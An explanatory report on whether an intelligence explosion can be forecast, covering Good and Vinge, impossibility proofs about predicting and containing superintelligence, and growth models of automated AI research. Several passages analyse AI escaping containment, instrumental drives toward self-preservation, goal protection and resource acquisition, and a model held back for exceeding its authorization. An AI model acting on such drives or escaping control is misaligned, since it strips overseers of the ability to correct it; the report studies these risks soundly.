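# Can an Intelligence Explosion Be Predicted, and Could Superintelligent Systems Solve the Problems They Create?

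## What an intelligence explosion is, and the two questions it raises

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow if AI systems took over the work of building better AI systems. People still direct that work today. If AI systems did it instead, and each new system did it better than the last, years of progress might take only months, and AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before most institutions had adjusted to human-level AI. AI researchers disagree about whether anything like this will happen.

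An intelligence explosion raises two questions. The first is whether anyone could forecast its start, speed or outcome, when it would produce systems far more intelligent than the forecasters. The second is whether people could count on those systems to deal with the new dangers the explosion might create. Both questions already appear in the 1965 paper that named the intelligence explosion.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

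Many writers call an intelligence explosion a "singularity", a word that goes back to an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of the theory of computing machines. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it after von Neumann died in February 1957. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. History seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The obituary gives this idea one sentence and doesn't connect it to thinking machines. On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann was mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War, but wrong about a calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it.

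Machines came in with the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity, and reasoned from there in a few steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So the ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than its own designers do, and could design one better than itself.
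3. The better machine could do the same again, and so could its successor.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 3 unstated. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord supplies it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he describes a chain in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Such a chain need not produce an explosion. Suppose that every machine improves on its predecessor, but by only half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. The chain never ends and each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for chips, data or human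 judgement, better machines can go on designing better machines without necessarily causing an explosion.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He didn't try to predict how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was hopeful about remedies, and his opening sentence says that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd, because the machine would supply the method of controlling it only if it were already fairly well under control.

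Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's mechanism in a talk at a symposium in Ohio. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea, since a machine more intelligent than humans would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once it arrived, he held, the old models of the world would fail. He thought it could also come from better human brains or from computer networks that "wake up", among other routes, but the current debate is almost entirely about AI.

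### Some vocabulary

*Superintelligence* is today's term for roughly what Good called ultraintelligence: an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A program that only beats everyone at chess, or only writes better code than most engineers, does not qualify. Vinge distinguished a mind that is just faster than a human mind from one that is different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog time.

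*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Writers use the phrase inconsistently, as Cunningham and colleagues complain. Some reserve it for an AI that builds its successor with no human help. Ord also applies it to loops in which people still do almost all the work and to loops whose gains soon fizzle out. The wide sense is more useful here, and in that sense recursive self-improvement can go on for years without an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes the best-known version of the loop, which runs through software: AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques behind new models. These improvements don't have to wait for a new chip factory.

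*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, and *post-takeoff* means after that period. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned, and its capability then makes the misalignment more harmful.

### How fast is an explosion?

Good's version has no number in it. Machines leave human intelligence far behind, and that could in principle take thirty years.

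GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy paper from September 2026, defines the explosion more specifically, as years of AI progress in months or less. Its many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and development (R&D). The paper argues that automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because anyone with enough chips can run many copies of an AI system at once. Those copies would then help build better successors.

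Economists often use a stricter definition. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Some simple equations behave this way. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 at time 0 and grows at a rate equal to A². The solution is A(t) = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 when t is 0.5 and 10 when t is 0.9, and it passes every finite number before t reaches 1. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. Modellers who use such equations think the curve might fit for a while, perhaps over a huge range of capability, before growth runs into some limit.

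Some cases meet one definition but not another. If automation made AI research twelve times faster and the pace then stayed constant, what used to be a year's progress would take a month. That would be an explosion by GovAI's definition, but progress would not be heading toward infinity. Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. If machines overtook humanity over several decades, that would fit Good's conclusion but not GovAI's definition.

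From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" in GovAI's sense, since the pace is what matters to anyone who has to react. The definition is vague in borderline cases, such as the situation in late 2026. AI already does a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer) finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, though humans remain central to the work. The researchers who handled the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited all its core ideas to people. For its November successor, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the AI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI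 systems, has assessed the rival laboratory Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. That is about two years of progress in twelve months, which counts as "years in months" only on a very literal reading. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important training stages by itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

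### Four questions about prediction

Predicting an intelligence explosion involves four questions: whether it will happen, when, how fast it will go, and what the resulting minds will do. A forecaster can do well on one of these and know almost nothing about the rest.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's leading systems. He also expected it before 2001, which was wrong. That error counts against his ability to forecast dates, but it barely weakens his argument that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion, because the argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

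A date for automating AI research also doesn't settle how much progress would speed up, or whether an explosion would follow. The essay *Should we pace AI self improvement* cites a simple METR model in which AI takes over more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032, but says the evidence is unclear on how automation will affect the speed of progress. A shortage of computing power, or diminishing returns to research, might leave capabilities growing at about the current rate.

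A theorist might also work out how quickly the loop would run once AI had taken over the research, without knowing in which decade that will happen.

What the minds would do is the most independent of the four. Someone who knew the date of the takeoff and the level of capability in each week of it would still not know whether the most capable system would do what people ask. Vinge committed himself to a 25-year window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but admitted that he had "only analogies" for the month or two after it. Similarly, engineers who found a reliable method of alignment would know a good deal about what a superintelligent system would aim at, but would learn nothing about the year it would arrive.

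Some of these questions may stay open even as evidence accumulates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data can leave their views unchanged. CSET concluded that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

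### Four kinds of problem

Whether superintelligent systems could solve the problems they create depends on the problem. Some people plan around the hope that they could. For example, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing obstacles, such as needless government bureaucracy, that would keep superintelligent AI from working on later challenges. The problems fall roughly into four kinds, though a severe enough case of one could easily cause another.

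Misaligned systems pursue something other than what their designers or users intend. A mild example comes from September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI noticed the problem and could decline to release the model. The makers of a superintelligent system with the same problem might not have that option, and if the system were also building its successors, it could, as Ord warns, corrupt every one of them.

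Dangerous technologies are a problem even when AI does exactly what its user asks, because the user may ask for something terrible. The standard example is someone starting a pandemic with a pathogen designed by AI. Aligning the AI more closely with its user's wishes would not prevent this.

An explosion could also concentrate power. At an ordinary pace, a company three months ahead of its rival has a somewhat better product for one season. If a year of progress takes a month, the same lead amounts to three years of progress, and the leader may have systems that its rival, or its own government, cannot match. GovAI counts the erosion of checks and balances among the main risks for this reason.

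The last kind is the gradual loss of human influence, which can happen even if machines obey and no one intends harm. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until truly productive work belonged to a small and shrinking elite. He also repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such tools might decide they no longer need citizens. A state that gets its tax revenue from automated firms and its defence from automated weapons can still hold elections, but it has less reason to care about the results because voters no longer have any work or military service to withhold.

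## The view that superhuman minds cannot be predicted

Vinge could offer only analogies for what would happen after superhuman minds arrived, and he didn't expect anyone else to do much better. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. Vinge reports that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put unknowable beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to such beings in the near future.

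Vinge had met this problem in his own fiction. The hero of his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee with human intelligence, and he proposed a sequel about a character with superhuman intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell Jr. turned it down, saying that nobody can write such a story. Classics of Science Fiction's blog post *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) repeats this anecdote from the writer Ted Chiang and argues that Campbell's reason is silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA. But a writer can describe a rocket without knowing how to build one, whereas to show a character solving a problem in a superhuman way, the writer has to find the solution. An author can partly get around this by spending a month on a deduction that the character makes in a second, but the result is a mind like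 the author's, only faster. If the character's mind is different in kind, more time doesn't help the author think of what it would think of.

### How much did Vinge claim?

In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, Vinge recalls choosing the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, partly because of black holes. Only a few types of information can get out of a black hole, and he thought that what came after superhuman intelligence would be similarly hidden from people. His slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005), also give the word's mathematical meaning, a place where some regularity fails, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The comparison with black holes allows more prediction than it seems to, because an astronomer who knows a black hole's mass, spin and electric charge can calculate how things will orbit it without knowing what fell in.

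Vinge also says that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People could understand the consequences of past inventions afterwards, even when they hadn't foreseen them. Vinge expects the consequences of superhuman intelligence to make no more sense to people than the modern world does to the goldfish. This is a claim about understanding, which is different from prediction. Twain could have understood the internet, but he could hardly have predicted it. Prediction is also possible without full understanding. Finney (1998), in an email discussion of Vinge's idea, pointed out that ants successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

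Vinge's 1993 essay claims that "our old models must be discarded", but he didn't take this completely literally. He also says there that people can still set the initial conditions, though he compares them to someone starting an avalanche, who may not know which nudge is the right one. Taken literally, the claim would make planning useless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good one.

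Vinge even predicts something about a superhuman mind. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the jailers' time. Vinge has little doubt that such a mind would find a way out, given some years of its own time, though he doesn't say how.

Bostrom raised his objection in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge (1998), replying in the email thread *Singularity*, reduced his thesis to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and it would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about the result himself. Hanson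 complained in the same thread that this only meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". His complaint is fair, because the milder thesis is hard to deny but leaves open which predictions fail.

### Three schools

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted writing about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

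| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. |
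| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until it reaches physical limits. |

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends the present curve of computing power to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will have built by then, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that the pace won't change when those minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other. If the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that intelligence will keep rising to physical limits,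 or that anyone can model the rise.

### Predicting it would make you as smart

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a general proof out of this idea. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

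1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. So nobody can predict all its decisions.

Step 3 works only if the person predicts by thinking the problem through. A clerk with a printout of the program and unlimited time could calculate every decision by hand without understanding any of them or being superintelligent. More realistically, engineers can test a copy of a system to see what it does before they release the original. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that this is running the system, not predicting it, and he cites Stephen Wolfram's view that running some complex programs is the only way to find out what they will do.

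The word "every" limits the conclusion more. It means only that everybody will miss at least one decision, so a person who predicts 99 out of 100 correctly is not a counterexample. Yampolskiy accepts this and says the proof doesn't rule out statistical prediction that beats chance. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the journal version in its references with "All Actions" in the title.

He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, but that doesn't follow. Someone who can't multiply two nine-digit numbers can't predict what a working calculator will display, but can be certain that the answer will be odd if both numbers are odd. Similarly, people might be certain that a system will never do one particular thing without being able to predict what it will do.

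### No general test for harm

Another impossibility argument comes from the theory of computation and makes no comparison between minds. It starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can take any program with any input and always say correctly which will happen. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, ask whether a program could check every other program for harm before it runs. They show that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem:

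1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and only if T finishes.
4. Ask the checker about the new program. "Harmful" would mean that T finishes, and "harmless" would mean that T runs forever.
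5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from checking to containment by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. A system that contained it perfectly would have to let it act only when the action would do no harm, which requires the impossible checker.

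A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 extends the undecidability of halting to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any formal framework rich enough for this purpose will leave some true facts about an AI's safety unproved. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of Rice's theorem, finding that it can't in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine is, for example, moral or contained. One reason for caution is that harm depends on more than a program's output, since the same command to open a valve does nothing in a simulation but may kill people at a dam.

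Even if the theorem applies in full, it has little to do with superintelligence, because it holds equally for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that nobody can prove that launching an app won't start a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligent machine, but they admit that computability theory can't answer that question.

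The theorem also rules out only a checker that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It doesn't rule out a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". If the operators run only the programs this checker clears, they will reject many harmless programs, but they won't run a harmful one.

Designers can go further and ignore the programs they don't intend to build, so they don't need a method that works for every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose starting with a finite set of operations that designers have proved to be aligned, and building systems only from these. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps, which removes the halting problem.

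This answers the theorem logically, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a superintelligence this way. Alfonseca and colleagues think nobody could, because proofs of correctness work for restricted programs such as train schedulers, while a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the whole world. Vinge worried in 1993 that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able, so commercial competition would favour machines without them. Neither objection has been proved, but the leading AI systems of 2026 get their abilities from training, and nobody assembles them from parts with proofs of correctness.

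Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about very simple machines that write marks on a tape. The puzzle is to find the most marks that a machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. No procedure answers this for every number of states. In 2016, the record for five states was 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and people believed about 40 other machines would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes answer particular cases of a question that no procedure answers in general, but even the five-state case took 35 years from the discovery of the record machine in 1989.

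### A champion and a club player

The main reply to Vinge is that people can still predict something about a smarter agent, even though they can't predict its actions. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, called this situation *Vingean uncertainty*. According to a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

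Chess puts numbers on this. The Elo system gives every player a rating and converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated A against a player rated B, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

When a player rated 2800, roughly world-champion level, faces a club player rated 1400, the exponent is −1400/400, or −3.5, and 10 to the power −3.5 is about 0.000316. The champion's expected score is therefore 1/1.000316, or about 0.9997, and the club player can expect roughly one point in 3,160 games. Players this far apart seldom meet in rated games, so the last digits are not very reliable, but there is little doubt about who would win. Between equal players the expected score is 0.5, and with a gap of 200 points it is only 0.76 for the stronger player.

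The club player still can't predict how he will lose. Even if he could guess the champion's next move correctly half the time, which is a generous estimate, his chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion. If he could predict every move, he could play those moves himself, and his rating would be higher than 1400. Yampolskiy's proof therefore holds for the champion's moves, but it doesn't apply to the result of the game. Yampolskiy also suggests estimating an observer's surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence. That may be about right for the moves, but the result becomes less surprising as the gap widens.

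All this assumes that the champion wants to win. If someone has paid her to lose, she is about as certain to lose as she was to win. Suppose the club player thinks there is a 90% chance that she is playing to win and a 10% chance that she will throw the game. The champion's expected score is now 0.9 × 0.9997, or about 0.90. If her rating were 3500, the second factor would rise to 0.99999, but her expected score would still be about 0.90. Almost all the remaining doubt is about her motive, and greater skill would not reduce it.

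A superintelligence's goals are the hard part to predict. One reply to Vinge, from an article on the discussion site LessWrong, is that if people can predict those goals, they can predict that the system will probably achieve them. Bostrom argued in 1998 that people could influence the goals because they would build the system. One could then list the values that its most influential creators might hold, and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfies one of them. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give the system values that nobody intended. Such a forecast can therefore be no more reliable than the forecaster's judgement of whether alignment will succeed. The same limit applies to an AI that tries to predict the behaviour of a smarter successor it is designing.

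Knowing a superintelligence's goal may not tell people what they most want to know, which is how it will pursue that goal. It makes no difference to the club player how he loses, but people have to live with whatever a superintelligence does on the way to its goal. Yampolskiy remarks that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a machine told to maximise happiness, which might find it efficient to destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. Someone could correctly predict that this machine would succeed by its own measure without foreseeing the destruction.

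### What can people foresee without knowing the goal?

Some predictions about an AI might hold for nearly any goal it could have. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing, acquire resources and improve their own abilities, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, that many different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. In an example from Arbital that Yampolskiy quotes, people find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but if they see superconducting cables, they can guess that it has to move electrical energy efficiently.

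Yampolskiy goes too far when he says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on these intermediate goals. A system that wants only to be switched off by noon has no reason to preserve itself after noon. The thesis also leaves open how far a system will go in pursuing these goals. Two systems may both want a reliable power supply, but one might buy a spare battery while the other takes over the grid. What each does will depend on what it wants the power for, what the alternatives would require and who can stop it. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect trouble from a badly aligned superintelligence, but it isn't enough to predict how much trouble or when.

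Physics and mathematics allow firmer predictions, mostly about what won't happen. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who contributed to Hanson's collection, gave the example of quantum cloning. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Fox thinks no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. If he is right, the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues applies to superintelligent systems too, and they, like people, couldn't build a perfect general test for harm.

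These limits allow many different futures. A government learns very little about the next ten years from knowing that nothing travels faster than light. Nielsen conceded that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions. People may also have some of the physics wrong. Arbital asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe, when people in the tenth century could not have imagined everything the twentieth could do.

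Bostrom suggested that if several independent superintelligent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. This approach requires less knowledge of what any one agent wants. Agents that waste resources lose ground to agents that don't, so the survivors will mostly be careful with resources, whatever they started out wanting. But Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competitors. If one system were far ahead of everyone else, competition would do little to constrain it, and forecasters would again have to guess its goals. Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, which would hold it to something nearer their pace. His argument has a similar weakness, since a system that could do without human cooperation wouldn't have to wait for it.

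In his own comment, Hanson disputed the goldfish analogy. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so he saw little reason to think that a new kind of mind could not be explained to them. He expected the view of the future to fade "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. His argument seems right about general principles but is less convincing about particular plans, because a clear explanation can still be too long for anyone to follow in the time available.

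### Inside and outside

How unpredictable an explosion looks also depends on the observer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished outsiders, who are ordinary humans watching from the old world, from insiders, who are part of the accelerating society. Suppose the insiders are minds running on computers that also run their whole world, and someone doubles the computers' speed. The insiders' thoughts and clocks speed up together, so they notice no change among themselves, though the world outside now appears to move at half speed. An explosion of pure speed would therefore look fairly ordinary to insiders, even though it would look spectacular to outsiders. Insiders could notice an increase in intelligence, however, because they would be solving problems they couldn't solve before.

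A friend of Vinge's in robotics made a related objection. He accepted Vinge's account except for the claim that the later world would be unintelligible, which he said wouldn't apply "if you are riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. Vinge largely agrees in the Lightspeed interview. If computers amplified human intelligence, he says, the later world would make sense to the people whose minds had grown with it, though not "to the likes of you and me". In a 1998 message that den Otter (1998) quotes and answers, Michael Lorrey argued that if a person's intelligence grows as the singularity approaches, the horizon of what that person can imagine moves back too, so nobody ever reaches it.

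That would be some comfort to the insiders. It helps outsiders only if insiders can explain what is happening in terms outsiders can follow, and if outsiders have reason to believe them. The people who decide whether to start an intelligence explosion have to decide as outsiders, before they have any enhancements that might let them understand its later stages.

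## The view that an intelligence explosion can be modelled and forecast

People may not need to understand a superhuman mind to prepare for one. It would help to know how quickly and how far AI would improve once it had taken over AI research. Economists forecast growth without knowing what anyone will invent, and some economists and AI researchers think they can forecast AI progress in the same way. They measure how much progress extra research has produced in the past, then calculate what would happen if the improved AI began to do the research itself.

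### Early calculations

In the simplest model, computers double in speed in two years, and the researchers who speed them up are programs running on them. After one doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

One of the founders of AI research published a more careful version in the 1980s. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall from four years to two. He wrote this as a pair of equations:

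dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

Here c is the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, x is computing power per dollar, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, the same spending buys more scientists as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more scientists make computing get cheaper faster. The constant 0.173 is ln(2)/4, which means x doubles every four years when c is 1. Together, the equations imply that c goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

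If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting prices buys the equivalent of the entire human community, and c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. This takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and about 21.5 years if R is 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, so a forecaster who badly misjudged the budget could still be roughly right about the date.

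Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations fail near it. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He compared the result to a single year in which the world received relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, space rockets, lasers and computers. He was least sure of the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so because of radically new technologies such as the transistor, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

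Hanson and Kurzweil extrapolated from longer stretches of history. Hanson divides economic history into a few *growth modes*, long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. On his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. The move to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the move to industry by about 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks machines that can replace human workers are the most plausible cause of such a jump. But two jumps are very few to generalise from, and they don't show that there will be a third.

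Kurzweil fitted curves to computing power per dollar over the twentieth century. He found that its doubling time shrank from about three years in the early decades to about one year at the end. If that trend continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. Like Hanson, he needed no theory of what superhuman minds would think about.

### The equation behind the modern models

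The equations from 1985 leave out something that economists consider very important. In them, a research community of a given size always delivers the same percentage improvement, however much it has already discovered. In most fields ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of economic growth in 1995, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt his central equation, which Ord writes as

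dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or waiting for each other. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the software has become four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at only half the previous percentage rate.

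A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Their number has to keep growing to hold the rate steady, and efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. This ratio is the *returns to research*, r. A forecaster can estimate r from the history of a field without knowing λ and β separately.

Now suppose that AI supplies all the labour. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into the equation gives

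dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, all the constants combine into a single one, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer. p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, and so exactly when r is above 1. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, here called p, while Forethought's papers use it for the ratio.

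For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, A reaches infinity after 1/(k(p − 1)) = 10 years. (Mistaking r for the exponent would give 5 years.) The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take five years. The next ten take two and a half years, and the ten after that take fifteen months. These times form the same halving series as before, except that each term now covers ten doublings.

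A slightly higher β gives a very different result. If β is 0.7 instead of 0.5, r is about 0.86 and p is 0.9. The first thousandfold improvement takes 10 years and the second takes another 20. Yet the two cases look fairly similar early on. After two years, the software is about nine times as efficient in the explosive case and six times as efficient in the other.

The modellers avoid Vinge's problem because their derivation does not depend on what the AI researchers think or how they think it. The drawback is that the model leaves out intelligence. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour. More efficient software means more researchers of the same quality, and the equation has no term for researchers with better ideas. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter. He also argues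 that the standard equation makes infinity too easy to reach, because it ignores how long each round of the feedback loop takes.

The constant λ is another weak point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that the standard models let research be divided up without limit, so that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI considers this implausible because only so many useful tasks can be worked on at once, though it still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion. Solomonoff suspected the opposite, arguing in an afterthought to his paper that the parts of one large machine would share knowledge far better than human colleagues do, so n times the capacity would give much more than n times the productivity. In modern notation, that means a λ above 1,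 but nobody has data on a research workforce of that kind.

### Putting probabilities on it

In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published the first detailed model of this sort for modern AI in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He divided work into many tasks and assumed that AI would take over more of them as its computing power grew and its algorithms improved. His model included research on both chips and software, and rising investment in each. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median was about three years, and he gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one year.

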